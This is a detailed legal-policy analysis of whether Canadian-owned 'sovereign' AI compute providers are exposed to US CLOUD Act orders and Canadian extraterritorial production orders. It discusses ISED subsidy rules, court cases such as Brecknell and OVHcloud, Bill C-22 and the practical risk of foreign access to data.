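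The fund's rules fit this description. In its 2025 guide, ISED said it would judge applications on criteria such as market potential, financial capacity, technological readiness, and benefits to Canada. It did not list the sensitivity of an applicant's data or its exposure to foreign courts. The three branches also leave out economic benefit, which is a large part of the government's case for the subsidy. *Sovereign AI* (2026), a report from the Canadian bank RBC, lists five dimensions of sovereignty, including economic and jurisdictional ones. ISED's definition would probably rate better against RBC's list because it supports Canadian firms, but it would still fall short on jurisdiction.

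Most private data also arguably doesn't need such strong protection. *From Sovereignty to Control* (2026), a paper from ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, recommends keeping the strictest controls for defence, intelligence and classified systems. It criticises the federal definition of digital sovereignty for combining several different issues, such as who can access data and who can administer systems. A startup that trains a model to predict restaurant bookings faces little risk from American courts. Refusing it the higher subsidy because its Canadian provider has an office in Seattle would hurt the provider and add almost no protection for the startup's data.

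This is a good argument against making exclusive jurisdiction a condition for every subsidised project, but a weaker answer to Geist's point that the gap exists. The Treasury Board wrote that a Canadian supplier may be within the jurisdiction of foreign courts, and that jurisdiction does not depend on whether the customer is a federal department or a startup. An American court that can order a provider to produce one customer's files can generally order the provider to produce another's.

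A startup may be less able than a federal department to protect its data. A department can write its own terms into a contract, while a small company will often have to accept the provider's. Encryption also helps an AI company less. Officials noted in the 2018 white paper that an application has to decrypt data before processing it, which leaves a readable copy in the cloud for a time. This is a small problem for a department archiving old records, but it affects the main service an AI company is paying for, since training a model means processing the data repeatedly.

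Ministers have also promised more than industrial development. In a September 2025 speech quoted in Mondaq's *The privacy advantage of Canadian data centres*, Solomon said of sovereign compute that "the key sensitive data, stays under Canadian law". The national AI strategy likewise refers to Canadian control and Canadian law. These statements are about computing for the country as a whole, so the limits of the Treasury Board's paper don't apply to them. It would be odd if they meant only that Canadian law applies to the data, perhaps alongside American law, because Canadian law already applied to data in a hyperscaler's Canadian data centre.

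The Senate of Canada's *Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026) records an April exchange about the government's call for proposals for sovereign data centres, in which a senator said that whether infrastructure is sovereign depends on "ownership, control and legal jurisdiction" as well as location. Seven months later, ISED's definition covered location, ownership and control, but not legal jurisdiction.

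Solomon specified that he meant key sensitive data and "not all Canadian data". That suggests a sensible compromise, in which only sensitive projects would need a provider beyond the reach of foreign courts. ISED's four conditions don't distinguish between sensitive projects and others. This matters from the start because the first call under the new rules is for health and life sciences. In the statement on the new rates that BetaKit quotes, Solomon gave detecting disease earlier and improving access to home care as examples of what Canadian companies are developing. Some projects in this field will use data that isn't private, such as the structures of molecules. Others will presumably train on the records of patients who had no say in which cloud the company chose.

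Part of the problem is the word "sovereign", which leads people to expect protection from foreign courts. Geist's criticism on data would be much weaker if ISED had called these suppliers "Canadian-owned compute providers", because few people would expect that label to tell them anything about American courts. A hospital that buys software from a startup advertising its use of sovereign compute might reasonably assume that no foreign court could demand the hospital's data. Polushin's remark to McIntyre that the definition applies strictly to the fund would not help the hospital much.

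The objection does not hold when the government buys cloud services for itself. Shared Services Canada's procurement for a Sovereign Canadian Cloud also gives priority to Canadian-owned and controlled providers. The data in that case belongs to the government, so the Treasury Board's framework clearly applies. Unless the department adds conditions about foreign ties, it could store federal records with a Canadian-owned company whose large American business puts it under the jurisdiction of American courts.

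## When a US court can demand data from a Canadian-owned company

Geist's criticism depends on when the US CLOUD Act (the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act) applies to a Canadian-owned company. As he reads it, the act applies only if a US court has jurisdiction over the company and the company has possession, custody or control of the data. "Ownership is not the test," Geist writes. He is right that ownership does not decide whether the court has jurisdiction, but it can still affect who controls the company's data.

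### What the statute requires

The CLOUD Act amended the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 law on how American investigators get data from communications and computing companies. It added section 2713 to title 18 of the U.S. Code, under which a provider's duty to disclose customer data applies even if the provider stores the data outside the United States.

In *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?*, the Balsillie Papers report that discussed BCE's exposure, Appleton (2026) traces the section to a dispute over a US warrant. Microsoft had refused to hand over a customer's emails because it kept them on servers in Ireland. Congress changed the law before the Supreme Court could rule, leaving the court nothing to decide.

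The duty applies to two kinds of provider. An electronic communication service lets people send and receive messages, as email and telephone companies do. A remote computing service offers the public "computer storage or processing services", which closely describes a company that rents out GPUs. Section 2703, which sets out the types of order, covers what a customer sends to a remote computing service and what computer processing makes from it, so it probably covers a trained AI model as well as the data a startup used to train it.

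American investigators generally need a warrant to obtain the contents of files and messages. Fekete and Salloum explain that a warrant requires probable cause, based on credible facts, to believe that there was a crime within US jurisdiction. It covers only the types of data it lists. Investigators can obtain records about a customer, such as subscriber details, with a court order or a subpoena, which require less evidence.

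Section 2703 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code requires a warrant only for messages that a communications provider has stored for 180 days or less. For older messages, and for files that a remote computing service holds, investigators can instead use a subpoena or court order if they notify the customer. In practice, they have mostly used warrants for all of these since 2010, when a federal appeals court ruled that the US Constitution protects the contents of email. A Canadian startup might not be able to rely on that ruling, because it is unclear how far the Constitution protects foreigners abroad.

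Canadian and American law differ most on records about the customer. Appleton cites 2014 and 2024 decisions in which the Supreme Court of Canada held that people keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in their subscriber information and internet addresses. American courts have long held that people lose much of their constitutional protection for information they give to a business. American investigators may therefore be able to subpoena records that Canadian police would need a judge's approval to see.

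Fekete and Salloum stress that the CLOUD Act applies only to criminal investigations, creates no surveillance powers and does not permit bulk collection. They also say that trade secrets are very rarely relevant to a criminal case. That should reassure most AI companies, although a model could become evidence if investigators suspected its developer of training it on stolen data.

### Enough links to the United States

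An American court can demand data under the CLOUD Act only if it already has power over the company under the constitutional rules on jurisdiction, because the Act does not itself grant that power. In *International Shoe* (1945), the Supreme Court held that a court can bind an outside company only if the company has "minimum contacts" with the place where the court sits. Those contacts must be deliberate, so a cloud provider that seeks American customers is more likely to have them than one whose Canadian customer happens to log in from a hotel in Florida.

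Under many federal laws, courts count a company's ties to the whole country instead of a single state. Suppose a Canadian provider has four customers in each of fifteen states. Four might be too few to give a state court jurisdiction, but a federal court could count all sixty. Appleton argues that this makes the threshold for jurisdiction "remarkably low" for Canadian companies with American customers, subsidiaries or stock listings.

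Lawyers describe the threshold differently. Fekete and Salloum write that a provider may come under a foreign court's jurisdiction if it has subsidiaries, offices, employees, customers or infrastructure in the country. The law firm Dentons, in the Mondaq article that quoted Solomon's speech, refers to foreign companies that are established in the United States or do "significant business" there. Appleton gives the longest list, including regular payments through American banks and contracts under American law. He is arguing against closer data-sharing with Washington, and he says only that such ties may be enough when added together. A staffed American office would almost certainly be enough, but it is much harder to say whether sixty customers who signed up through a website would be.

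The US Department of Justice maintains that the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process "strictly" limits American courts' power over foreign providers. Appleton rejects this, relying on work by the legal scholar Tim Cochrane, who doubts that the amendment meaningfully restricts courts in CLOUD Act cases. The Supreme Court later gave that doubt some support in *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization*, a 2025 case about lawsuits by victims of terrorism, when it held that the Fifth Amendment limits federal courts less tightly than the Fourteenth limits state courts. The decision didn't concern cloud providers, but it makes a constitutional defence look less dependable for a Canadian company with modest American ties.

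How closely a company's American business must relate to the data is also uncertain. US courts usually let people sue a foreign company only over matters connected to its activities in the United States. A Canadian provider could argue that its sales in Oregon are unrelated to a Toronto startup's files.

An older case suggests that American courts may not be very receptive to that argument. In the 1980s, a federal grand jury in Florida investigating drug trafficking and tax evasion subpoenaed records from the Bahamas and Cayman Islands branches of the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank, by serving its Miami office. The courts enforced the subpoena. The case involved bank records and predates the Stored Communications Act, so it is not a direct precedent for cloud computing, but it shows that American courts were ordering Canadian-owned companies to produce records from abroad decades before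 the CLOUD Act.

The bank also had a practical reason to take the order seriously, since it had a business in Florida to protect. A court can fine a company that disobeys, but the fine is hard to collect if the company has no property, staff or income in the United States. Geist reflects this in his 2025 column when he asks whether the links to the United States are strong enough for a court to "comfortably" issue a binding order.

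### Control within a group of companies

A provider clearly possesses the customer files it stores on its own servers. Whether a company controls data is harder to judge when a US court has jurisdiction over that company but a different company holds the data.

Appleton writes that American courts look at whether a company has the practical ability to get the data. He cites research by Justin Hemmings, Sreenidhi Srinivasan and Peter Swire, who found that courts consider both legal control, such as ownership or contract rights, and day-to-day control, such as an administrator's login. Either can be enough if substantial. A company cannot escape an order just by keeping the data in a separate subsidiary.

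An American parent usually has legal control of its Canadian subsidiary because it can replace the directors and tell the managers what to do. The law firm Dentons describes a somewhat stricter test, in which the parent must exercise substantial control and the two companies' operations must be significantly integrated. It says control could arise from arrangements such as shared login credentials or a contractual right to inspect "books and records" that extends to customers' data. Separate staff and systems support the subsidiary's argument that its parent lacks control, but not if the parent can still order it to hand over the encryption keys.

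An American subsidiary is less likely to control its Canadian parent's data. Fekete and Salloum write that US investigators can serve an order on an American company for data "held by a foreign parent or affiliate", but a court must find that the American company has control. A sales office in Seattle with no access to the storage in Toronto would have a good defence. The defence would be much weaker if engineers in Seattle looked after the Toronto systems overnight and could open customers' files.

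Geist's remark about ownership needs qualifying. The most obvious way for an American court to reach data in Canada is to order an American parent company to get it from its Canadian subsidiary. Canadian ownership rules this out, but it does not protect the data if Americans can log in to the company's systems.

### When another country's law forbids disclosure

A provider can ask the US court to cancel or narrow an order that conflicts with foreign law. In the CLOUD Act's findings, printed with the U.S. Code's *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access* chapter, Congress acknowledged that American law may require a company to disclose data that foreign law prohibits it from disclosing.

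The objection rests on comity, the respect that courts show to other countries' laws. Fekete and Salloum note that section 103(c) of the CLOUD Act preserves comity as a ground for objecting. A court can drop the order in response, but it doesn't have to. It weighs the other country's interest in secrecy against the American interest in the investigation, and Appleton argues that the American interest routinely prevails.

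Geist's main example is the Bank of Nova Scotia, which argued that Bahamian secrecy law prohibited it from handing over the records. The appeals court said it could not let American criminal investigations be "thwarted" whenever they conflicted with another state's interests. The bank's fines came to US$1.825 million, and the Supreme Court declined to hear its case.

Geist is more hopeful about Canadian law. He suggests that Canada modernise its privacy laws so that a company could face serious penalties at home for obeying a foreign order. Lawyers call such a law a blocking statute. The company could then show the US court that it faced a real conflict, which might persuade the court to limit the order. Appleton similarly proposes updating Canada's Foreign Extraterritorial Measures Act so that ministers could block demands for digital data. The Bank of Nova Scotia's experience suggests that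 neither change would reliably protect companies, though a stronger Canadian law might still help when investigators could get the same evidence another way.

Appleton writes that the CLOUD Act gives the startup whose data is at issue no right to challenge the order and no remedy after disclosure, so the startup depends on its provider to object. Large American companies may be better at objecting than small Canadian ones. Microsoft, for example, promised in December 2025 to challenge orders for Canadian customers' data that conflicted with Canadian law. A young Canadian cloud company with an office in Boston might decide that it could not afford a legal challenge.

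### Three providers

Suppose three providers each run GPUs in Ontario and store a health startup's patient records there, along with the model the startup trained on those records. An American prosecutor investigating medical fraud believes some of the records are evidence.

**Provider A** is Canadian-owned and has all its staff, customers and equipment in Canada. A US court probably could not compel it to hand over records, but a US prosecutor can still request them under the two countries' mutual legal assistance treaty. The American government sends the request to the Canadian government, whose officials check that it complies with Canadian law. If the evidence requires a court order, a Canadian judge decides whether to grant one. Canada then sends the records the provider produces, usually with conditions on their use. American investigators may therefore still get a customer's data,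 but Canadian institutions decide what they receive.

A could lose this protection without selling anything in the United States. If it hired an American company to administer its servers remotely, the prosecutor could serve an order on that company. The prosecutor might also serve one on an American investor that had negotiated a right to inspect records that included customers' files. Neither arrangement would necessarily change A's ownership or move its data out of Canada, so A might still meet ISED's conditions. Appleton also notes that much of the internet traffic between Canadians passes through American networks. That can expose data before it reaches A.

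**Provider B** is also Canadian-owned but does business in the United States. How exposed it is depends on how it has arranged that business.

| How B does business in the United States | Can a US court bind B? | Who can get the Ontario data? | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company runs data centres in both countries | Very probably | B itself | High |
| A separate US subsidiary, whose engineers can log in to the Ontario systems | Arguably; it can certainly bind the subsidiary | B and the subsidiary | High |
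| A separate US subsidiary with no access to the Ontario systems | Arguably; it can certainly bind the subsidiary | Only B | Uncertain |
| No US office, but some US customers, whom B serves from Ontario | Depends on how many there are and whether B sought them out | B itself | Uncertain |

If the US subsidiary has no access to the data, the outcome depends on whether a US court has jurisdiction over the Canadian parent itself. The parent would argue that its only connection to the US is owning shares in an American company. The prosecutor would look for other connections, such as a stock listing in New York or contracts between the parent and American customers.

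**Provider C** is the Canadian subsidiary of an American cloud company. The parent is subject to American courts and can usually obtain the data, because it owns C and runs shared systems. C might avoid an order if its parent had no technical or legal way to access customers' files, but few American companies set up a subsidiary that way. A Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath in June 2025 that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to US authorities without French permission.

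The subsidy rules group A with B and exclude C, but B's exposure to a US prosecutor's demand for data depends on how it is organized. B is about as exposed as C if it runs one company across both countries or gives American engineers access to its Ontario systems. If it keeps its American business fully separate, it may be nearly as safe as A. ISED's four conditions don't require B to disclose which arrangement it uses, so a startup comparing "sovereign" providers would have to ask.

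### BCE and TELUS

BCE and TELUS, two of Canada's largest telecommunications companies, show how hard it can be to apply these tests to a real business. Both sell AI computing in Canada, though ISED would decide whether either qualifies as a sovereign provider. BCE bought Ziply Fiber, which provides internet service in Washington, Oregon, Idaho and Montana, for about C$5 billion. TELUS owns TELUS Digital, whose American subsidiary has its headquarters in Las Vegas and employs more than 1,600 people. BCE and TELUS also list their shares on the New York Stock Exchange.

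Appleton's conclusion that BCE is "almost certainly" subject to the CLOUD Act is surely correct for Ziply, an American company with American customers. It is less certain for a Toronto startup's files on BCE's Canadian servers. Because Ziply is a separate subsidiary, a US court could obtain those files through it only if Ziply had some way of getting them. Otherwise, the court would have to find that BCE itself had enough American ties to fall under its jurisdiction. That is quite plausible, given BCE's stock listing, its American investors and the size of the Ziply purchase, but BCE could contest it.

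With TELUS the question is more about control. According to Appleton, TELUS Digital handles customer service, data processing and data annotation (labelling data for AI training) for other companies. A business like that seems more likely to share computer systems across the border than one that runs fibre to houses in Idaho. Canadian AI customers would be much more exposed if TELUS gave its Las Vegas staff access to the systems that store their data than if it kept the systems apart.

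In his 2025 column, Geist wrote that Canada's larger telecoms are "as vulnerable to a U.S. court order" as their Silicon Valley competitors. That is a little too strong, because Amazon could hardly deny that American courts have power over it or that it controls its own subsidiaries, while BCE and TELUS could contest at least one of those points for data in Canada. But they might well lose, so a customer that chose either company to avoid American courts would be taking a risk.

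### Does Canadian control put a data centre beyond the Act?

Dentons appears to contradict Geist. In its article, the law firm describes a data centre exclusively under Canadian control as "out of scope of the CLOUD Act" and says that US authorities would have to use the treaty process to get data from it. Geist's view is closer to that of Fekete and Salloum, of the law firm Osler, who write that a Canadian-owned provider with operations or representatives abroad may be subject to foreign orders.

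The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Dentons later explains that by control it means no company subject to US jurisdiction should be able to obtain the data or direct someone else to produce it. It adds that the Canadian company should manage its systems and encryption keys entirely in Canada. The company must also have no US offices, no US agents to receive legal papers and no marketing aimed at Americans, although Dentons qualifies this with "as the business model allows".

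Provider A is a data centre that meets all those conditions. Fekete and Salloum agree that using such a provider "may be effective at achieving data sovereignty", as long as people can access the data only from Canada. *Data Sovereignty*, a follow-up article by Fekete (2025), is slightly more cautious: a Canadian-owned and operated service may protect data from "some" foreign orders.

Dentons offers little support for the idea that ISED's definition prevents US courts from demanding data. A provider with a sales team in Chicago could meet that definition without meeting Dentons' conditions.

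Dentons also gives a misleading reason for its conclusion. It says that Canadian-controlled data centres are out of scope because Canada and the United States have no agreement under the CLOUD Act. The lack of an agreement matters to provider A, but it doesn't protect provider B, because section 2713 already applies to any provider that a US court has jurisdiction over, whether or not the provider's home country has signed an agreement.

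### The Canada–US agreement

The CLOUD Act extends American orders to data abroad. It also lets the US government make agreements with other countries that allow each country's investigators to send requests directly to providers in the other country. The United Kingdom and Australia have such agreements, and Canada has been negotiating one since March 2022.

Canada does not yet have a CLOUD Act agreement with the United States. Salgado (2026) reported in *Chasing Surveillance Powers, Canada Risks the CLOUD Act Deal It Needs* that, as of August 2026, the two countries had not reached an agreement and Congress was not considering one. Congress has at least 180 days to review an agreement before it can take effect, so even one sent to Congress the day after that report could not be in force in December.

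Canada has more to gain from an agreement than the United States does, because American companies hold so much of the data that Canadian police want. Richard Salgado, who testified to Congress about the British agreement, writes that Canadian requests through the treaty process take roughly three to six months. US law often prohibits American providers from answering foreign police directly. An agreement would lift that prohibition for qualifying requests, which would have to concern serious crimes, identify specific accounts and be open to independent review.

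An agreement would affect A more than the other two providers. American investigators could send requests directly to A instead of going through the Canadian government. Cynthia Khoo, a technology and human rights lawyer writing in Policy Options (2026), warns that this would bypass Canadian courts and leave "little meaningful shield" for data that a Canadian company stores in Canada. It is less clear that A would have to comply. According to Salgado, agreements open a direct route for requests and remove laws that prevent providers from answering, but a request must still satisfy the law of the country making it. If American courts had no power over A, its duty to answer might depend on the Canadian law implementing the agreement.

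The health startup would also have some protection. Under the existing model, US investigators could not use an agreement to target Canadians or people in Canada, even by naming an American as a pretext. Khoo worries that they would still collect Canadians' data incidentally, for instance in messages between a Canadian and an American suspect. She also fears "reverse warrants", which demand a list of everyone who searched for a term or was in a certain place. Reverse warrants would be hard to reconcile with the requirement to identify specific accounts, but incidental collection is a real risk, especially with a dataset that mixes Canadian and American patients.

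American courts can already issue orders to B and C, and would still be able to under an agreement, but an agreement could give the two companies another ground for objecting. Under the CLOUD Act, a provider can ask a court to cancel an order if the customer is not American and does not live in the United States, and if disclosure could break the law of a country that has a qualifying agreement. Because Canada has no agreement, its providers have only the older comity argument. Dentons says agreements would narrow the grounds for objection, since a company could challenge a request only under the law of the country that issued it. That seems to apply to requests made through an agreement, such as one sent to A, and not to the orders American courts can already issue to B and C.

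Canada's proposed surveillance law, the lawful access bill C-22, has complicated the talks. It would let ministers require providers to build capabilities for police and intelligence agencies. Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, argues that the bill would bring an agreement closer, according to Citizen Lab's *Trump Wants to Tap Your Phone. Ottawa Might Let Him* (2026). Salgado thinks it could prevent one, because members of Congress object to foreign governments weakening the security of American products. Members reacted angrily in 2025 to reports that Britain had secretly ordered Apple to make encrypted customer data readable, and in May 2026 several wrote to Canada's public safety minister about Bill C-22.

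Robertson and Salgado could both be right. The critics who see the bill as preparation for an agreement worry mainly about its provisions on sharing data with foreign states, whereas Salgado objects to the powers over providers in Part 2. The House of Commons added limits on those powers, but he considers the limits inadequate. Geist (2026) reported in *I Obviously Believe It Can* that the Senate passed the bill on 3 December by 58 votes to 6. Senators had first defeated an amendment that would have stopped the government from using Part 2 to make providers decrypt information or weaken encryption. The bill has gone back to the House with modest changes, and the part that Washington dislikes most is largely intact.

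## Canada's own orders for data held abroad

Geist writes that foreign access to data is "not solely a U.S. legislative issue", since Canada takes the same approach as the United States, the country that Canadians worried about such access usually have in mind. He is mostly right. Canadian judges have ordered foreign companies to produce data stored in other countries, and in 2026 Canadian authorities charged a French cloud company with failing to obey. The main difference is that Congress stated in a statute that American orders can cover data abroad, while Canadian judges have had to infer this power from a law that doesn't mention such data.

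### How a production order works

A production order is a court order that requires a person or company to give documents or data to investigators. Police apply to a judge for the general kind under section 487.014 of Canada's Criminal Code, usually without the company present. They must show reasonable grounds to believe that an offence was committed and that the company possesses or controls evidence of it. Police can use the order to get fairly private material, including emails, according to Department of Justice Canada's *Proposed changes to laws on timely access to information*. The company is usually a third party that holds records about a suspect.

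A search warrant lets police enter a place, so the court needs power over that place. A judge in Ottawa can't send the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal police force, to search an office in Paris. But a production order makes a company retrieve the records itself, so the court needs power over the company, and where the records are kept may not matter. The CLOUD Act also relies on power over the company.

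A company can ask a judge to change or cancel the order, for instance because the law protects the data from disclosure. If it loses and still refuses to comply, it can face criminal charges.

The Criminal Code does not specify whether a judge can make such an order against a company based abroad. Its only provision on territory is that the order "has effect throughout Canada". Before 2018, the answer depended on the province, according to the law firm McInnes Cooper (2018). Some courts refused if the company was wholly outside Canada, some wanted a Canadian address where police could deliver the order, and others did not seem to object either way.

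### Craigslist's virtual presence

The leading case is *British Columbia (Attorney General) v. Brecknell*, which the province's Court of Appeal decided on 9 January 2018. Police investigating an alleged offence in a British Columbia community wanted records about a posting on Craigslist, the American classified-advertising site. Schmidt, writing for the law firm Bennett Jones, recounts that two lower courts refused to issue an order for the records. They were concerned that the order would use a power outside Canada that Parliament had not granted, according to passages of the judgment reproduced in *Une ordonnance de communication n'a aucun effet extraterritorial* (2018), a post on a criminal law blog.

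The Court of Appeal allowed the order. It accepted that Parliament must say so explicitly if it wants Canadian law to override another country's sovereignty, and that section 487.014 contains no such statement. But it found that Craigslist was present in British Columbia through its website, although it had no office there. On that view, the order was addressed to a company inside the province, which would bring its records to an officer there.

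Craigslist had already told police that it would comply if they obtained an order. A Canadian lawyer who helps companies respond to police demands stresses this in a blog post, *What digital sovereignty?* (2025). The lawyer argues that Craigslist had in effect accepted Canadian jurisdiction, so the court had no need to invent a "virtual presence". The lawyer also argues that an order is only a request if Canada cannot prosecute a company for ignoring it. Craigslist took no part in the case, and only prosecutors argued the point until the appeal, when the court appointed a lawyer to help it consider the other side.

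Decisions from British Columbia do not bind courts in other provinces, but several of those courts have reached the same conclusion. In 2022, Alberta's Court of Appeal followed *Brecknell* in a case about whether prosecutors could use data that Facebook had produced from the United States. Quebec's Superior Court considered an order for Snapchat data stored in California and held that what mattered was possession or control, according to McMillan's *Quebec Superior Court Orders That Corporations Must Provide Information to Police*. Wayne Gorman, a Newfoundland judge, was less persuaded when he considered a similar application in a child extortion case. *Extra territorial production orders*, a legal news item, called his decision a "rejoinder".

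Craigslist and Facebook were both willing to cooperate, so neither appeal court had to deal with a company that refused.

### OVHcloud's refusal

OVHcloud, a French company that rents out servers and cloud computing, refused to comply with a Canadian court order for data held abroad. On 19 April 2024 the Ontario Court of Justice ordered its French parent and its Canadian subsidiary to produce records connected with four internet addresses, which the RCMP wanted for a national security investigation. The servers were in France, Britain and Australia. Police sought subscriber information and metadata (records about communications), not the contents of messages.

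The parent company argued that it did not operate in Canada and that French law prohibited it from complying. A French blocking statute, passed in 1968 and strengthened in 2022, bars companies from giving economically sensitive information to foreign authorities except through official channels. heise online's *Canadian Court*, an account based on court documents, reports penalties of up to six months in prison and €90,000 per violation. The French economy ministry wrote two letters warning that direct disclosure would be illegal. The justice ministry promised to speed up Canada's request if it came through the two countries' legal assistance treaty. OVHcloud had already preserved the data.

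On 25 September 2025 Judge Heather Perkins-McVey upheld the order against both companies. She found that the Canadian subsidiary had enough control of the data, partly because it had helped police with a foreign internet address before. She also found that the parent was within her jurisdiction because it had a virtual presence in Canada, relying on OVHcloud's Canadian data centres and a website that presented the group as a single global business. She accepted that the French blocking statute applied, but saw little risk that France would prosecute, because it had rarely enforced the law. In her view, police could choose between the treaty and a production order, and the national security interest outweighed respect for French law.

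The finding about the subsidiary looks like the weakest part of the ruling. heise online reports that the subsidiary had no technical access to the parent's data in Europe. *What digital sovereignty?* fairly objects that passing on a request the parent is free to decline shows cooperation, not control. The lawyer adds that subsidiaries now have a reason to stop helping police informally, since a judge might later use that help against them. The finding about the parent is easier to defend, because a group that sells cloud services from data centres in Canada has a much stronger connection to the country than Craigslist had to British Columbia. OVHcloud would answer that the connection belongs to its subsidiary.

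OVHcloud asked the Ontario Superior Court in late October 2025 to review the decision and suspend the order, which had a deadline of 27 October. No ruling on that application appears to have been published. In the latest known step, OVHcloud (2026) confirmed on 31 July 2026 that Canadian authorities had charged both companies with failing to comply with the order and with obstruction of justice. It said they would fight the charges.

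By then, 27 months had passed since the original order. OVHcloud says French authorities would handle a treaty request within weeks. If so, Canada could probably have obtained the data long ago, and the prosecution is as much about establishing that Canadian courts can bind the company as about these four addresses.

### What Bill C-22 would add

Bill C-22 would give police a weaker way to get some of the same data. A judge could authorise an officer to ask a foreign company for subscriber information or transmission data, which is roughly information about where a message came from and where it went. The company would have to offer telecommunications, or services delivered by telecommunications, to the public, a description that seems to include many cloud providers. The request would not cover the contents of files, so police could not use it to get a startup's training data or finished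 model.

In March, Geist (2026) explained in *Scoping in the Tech Giants* that the company would be free to refuse. American law lets providers hand over this kind of data voluntarily, but Canadian courts may not admit it as evidence if no judge approved the request first. C-22 would fix that, and police would need only "reasonable grounds to suspect", a lower standard than the one for a general production order. Geist objects that no foreign court would check the request, whereas one does under the treaty process.

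He also wrote in that March post that a Canadian production order "has no extraterritorial force" and that Google has no duty to obey one because it is in California. Both claims are hard to reconcile with his December remark that Canada takes the same approach as the United States, and with *Brecknell* and the OVHcloud ruling. They are more accurate as a description of enforcement, because Canada can do little to a company that has nothing in Canada.

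C-22 could reopen the question of what judges may order. A company in OVHcloud's position might argue that Parliament would have had little reason to create a voluntary request if judges could already compel the same disclosure. Prosecutors could reply that the request is for companies with no real connection to Canada, and that production orders still apply to other companies. The request alone would not have resolved the OVHcloud dispute, because French law would still have prohibited the company from answering outside official channels.

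An international agreement might provide such a channel. At a briefing on an earlier bill, C-2, Justice officials said its international provisions were meant to let Canada ratify the Second Additional Protocol to the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime. Article 7 of the protocol lets authorities in one member country send an order for subscriber information directly to a provider in another. Countries may opt out of the article when they ratify, and Canada's Privacy Commissioner recommended that Canada do so.

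C-22 would also help foreign authorities get data from Canada. According to Parliament's summary of the bill at third reading, the justice minister could authorise arrangements for enforcing foreign decisions that compel someone in Canada to produce subscriber information or transmission data they hold. This could affect even a Canadian-owned provider with no foreign business. Canadian authorities would still have a say in whether the foreign decision took effect, which they do not have when an American court orders a provider directly.

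The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. The House of Commons passed it on 18 June, according to openparliament.ca's *Lawful Access Act, 2026* (2026). Geist (2026) reported in *Doubling Down on Metadata* that the Senate's national security committee finished with the bill on 25 November after adopting 11 amendments, which left most privacy concerns unchanged. After the full Senate's vote, the House still had to decide whether to accept the changes.

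### The Canadian and American tests compared

| | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Does the statute cover data stored abroad? | It is silent, and judges have applied it to such data | Yes, expressly |
| Link to the country | "Virtual presence", or a real and substantial connection | Deliberate "minimum contacts" |
| Control of the data | Possession or control | Possession, custody or control |
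| Conflicting foreign law | A judge may change or cancel the order | A judge may narrow or cancel the order |

Both countries' tests leave unclear how weak a link can be and still count. A website that carries advertisements for a particular city, as Craigslist does, might well satisfy either test. The Canadian test is also hard to reconcile with civil cases, in which, as *What digital sovereignty?* points out, the Supreme Court of Canada has warned that carrying on business requires some actual presence. The police could therefore compel a foreign company to produce data even when its ties to Canada are too weak for a Canadian customer to sue it there.

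Courts in both countries accept that a parent can usually get its subsidiary's records. A Quebec court applied that reasoning in 2025, finding that TD Bank had enough control over a foreign subsidiary to produce its records. The OVHcloud ruling goes further because it treats a subsidiary as controlling data that its parent holds. American courts can also find such control, but they look for a legal right or a practical ability to get the data. If heise online is correct that the subsidiary lacks access, the Ontario court required less than American courts do.

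That matters for a Canadian-owned cloud company that shuts its American subsidiary out of its Ontario systems to keep files from American courts. OVHcloud had a similar arrangement with its Canadian subsidiary, and it did not stop an Ontario court from ordering the company to hand over data. An American judge would not have to follow the Ontario ruling, but Canada would have weak grounds to object if an American court used the same reasoning.

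Canadian courts sometimes accommodate foreign law. In 2024 the Ontario Divisional Court upheld an order that let the German carmaker BMW black out personal data protected by European privacy law, according to Fasken's *International Comity Prevails* (2024), a bulletin from the firm that represented BMW. But that was a civil lawsuit, and the personal data was irrelevant to it, so respecting European law did little harm to the other side. In the OVHcloud case, the police wanted the protected data itself. The judge gave French law about as much weight as American judges gave Bahamian secrecy law when they fined the Bank of Nova Scotia in the 1980s.

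The judge's reasoning also suggests a problem with Geist's proposal for serious Canadian penalties against companies that obey foreign orders. The French statute already allows prison sentences, and the French government said in writing that it applied, but the judge discounted it because prosecutions were rare. If American judges took a similar view of a Canadian law, Canada would need to show that it was willing to punish its own cloud companies, and it might be reluctant to punish firms it had just paid startups to use.

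### What Canada can reasonably ask for

Overlapping claims to data are a normal result of companies working across borders. In *Balancing sovereignty and innovation*, the law firm CMS cites as examples a British law on overseas production orders, similar powers in EU countries and the OVHcloud case. CMS is arguing against European rules that would disqualify cloud providers because of the CLOUD Act, but the examples do not depend on that argument.

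Canada would therefore have trouble asking Washington to recognise exclusive Canadian jurisdiction over everything a Canadian-owned company stores in Canada. American negotiators could reply that Canada is prosecuting a French company, OVHcloud, over data in France, despite the French government's written objections. OVHcloud's chief executive, Octave Klaba, says its customers rely on the laws of the place where their data "resides" to protect it. Canadian ministers make nearly the same promise when they talk about keeping sensitive data under Canadian law.

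A stricter subsidy rule would be easier to justify because it would not require the United States to give up anything. ISED could pay the highest rate only for providers with no American operations, on the ordinary assumption that American courts will use whatever power they have. Canada can assume this even though its own courts do the same. However, too few suppliers might qualify under such a rule.

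Canada's own orders for data held abroad don't make foreign access safe for Canadians. A patient in Ontario whose records end up with an American prosecutor gains nothing from the RCMP's ability to investigate OVHcloud's customers. The exposure is also unequal, because American companies hold much more Canadian data than Canadian companies hold of other countries' data, and Canadian law protects subscriber records more strongly than American law does. The OVHcloud order was also fairly narrow, covering four addresses and no message contents, whereas an American warrant served on an AI cloud provider could require the files themselves.

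## How much foreign access to data matters in practice

American courts can demand files from some Canadian-owned providers, but a startup choosing where to train its model also needs to know how often they do. Fekete and Salloum, the Osler lawyers, think they hardly ever do. They argue that a business should manage foreign access like any other risk, by weighing the sensitivity of its data against the cost of protecting it and the technical safeguards it could use instead.

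### The case for managing the risk

Like the Treasury Board, Fekete and Salloum knew of no documented case of foreign access to a Canadian enterprise's cloud data when they wrote in October 2025. They add that large cloud companies very rarely disclose business customers' content stored outside the United States, judging by the worldwide figures these companies publish.

Avoiding a risk that small can be expensive. A company that keeps everything on its own premises has to pay for hardware, security, backups and skilled staff, and its cyber defences may be weaker than a big cloud provider's. For most companies, theft by hackers is probably a greater danger than an American warrant, so moving data out of US courts' reach could make it less safe overall. Like ITIF, Fekete and Salloum would reserve the strictest arrangements for defence and national security.

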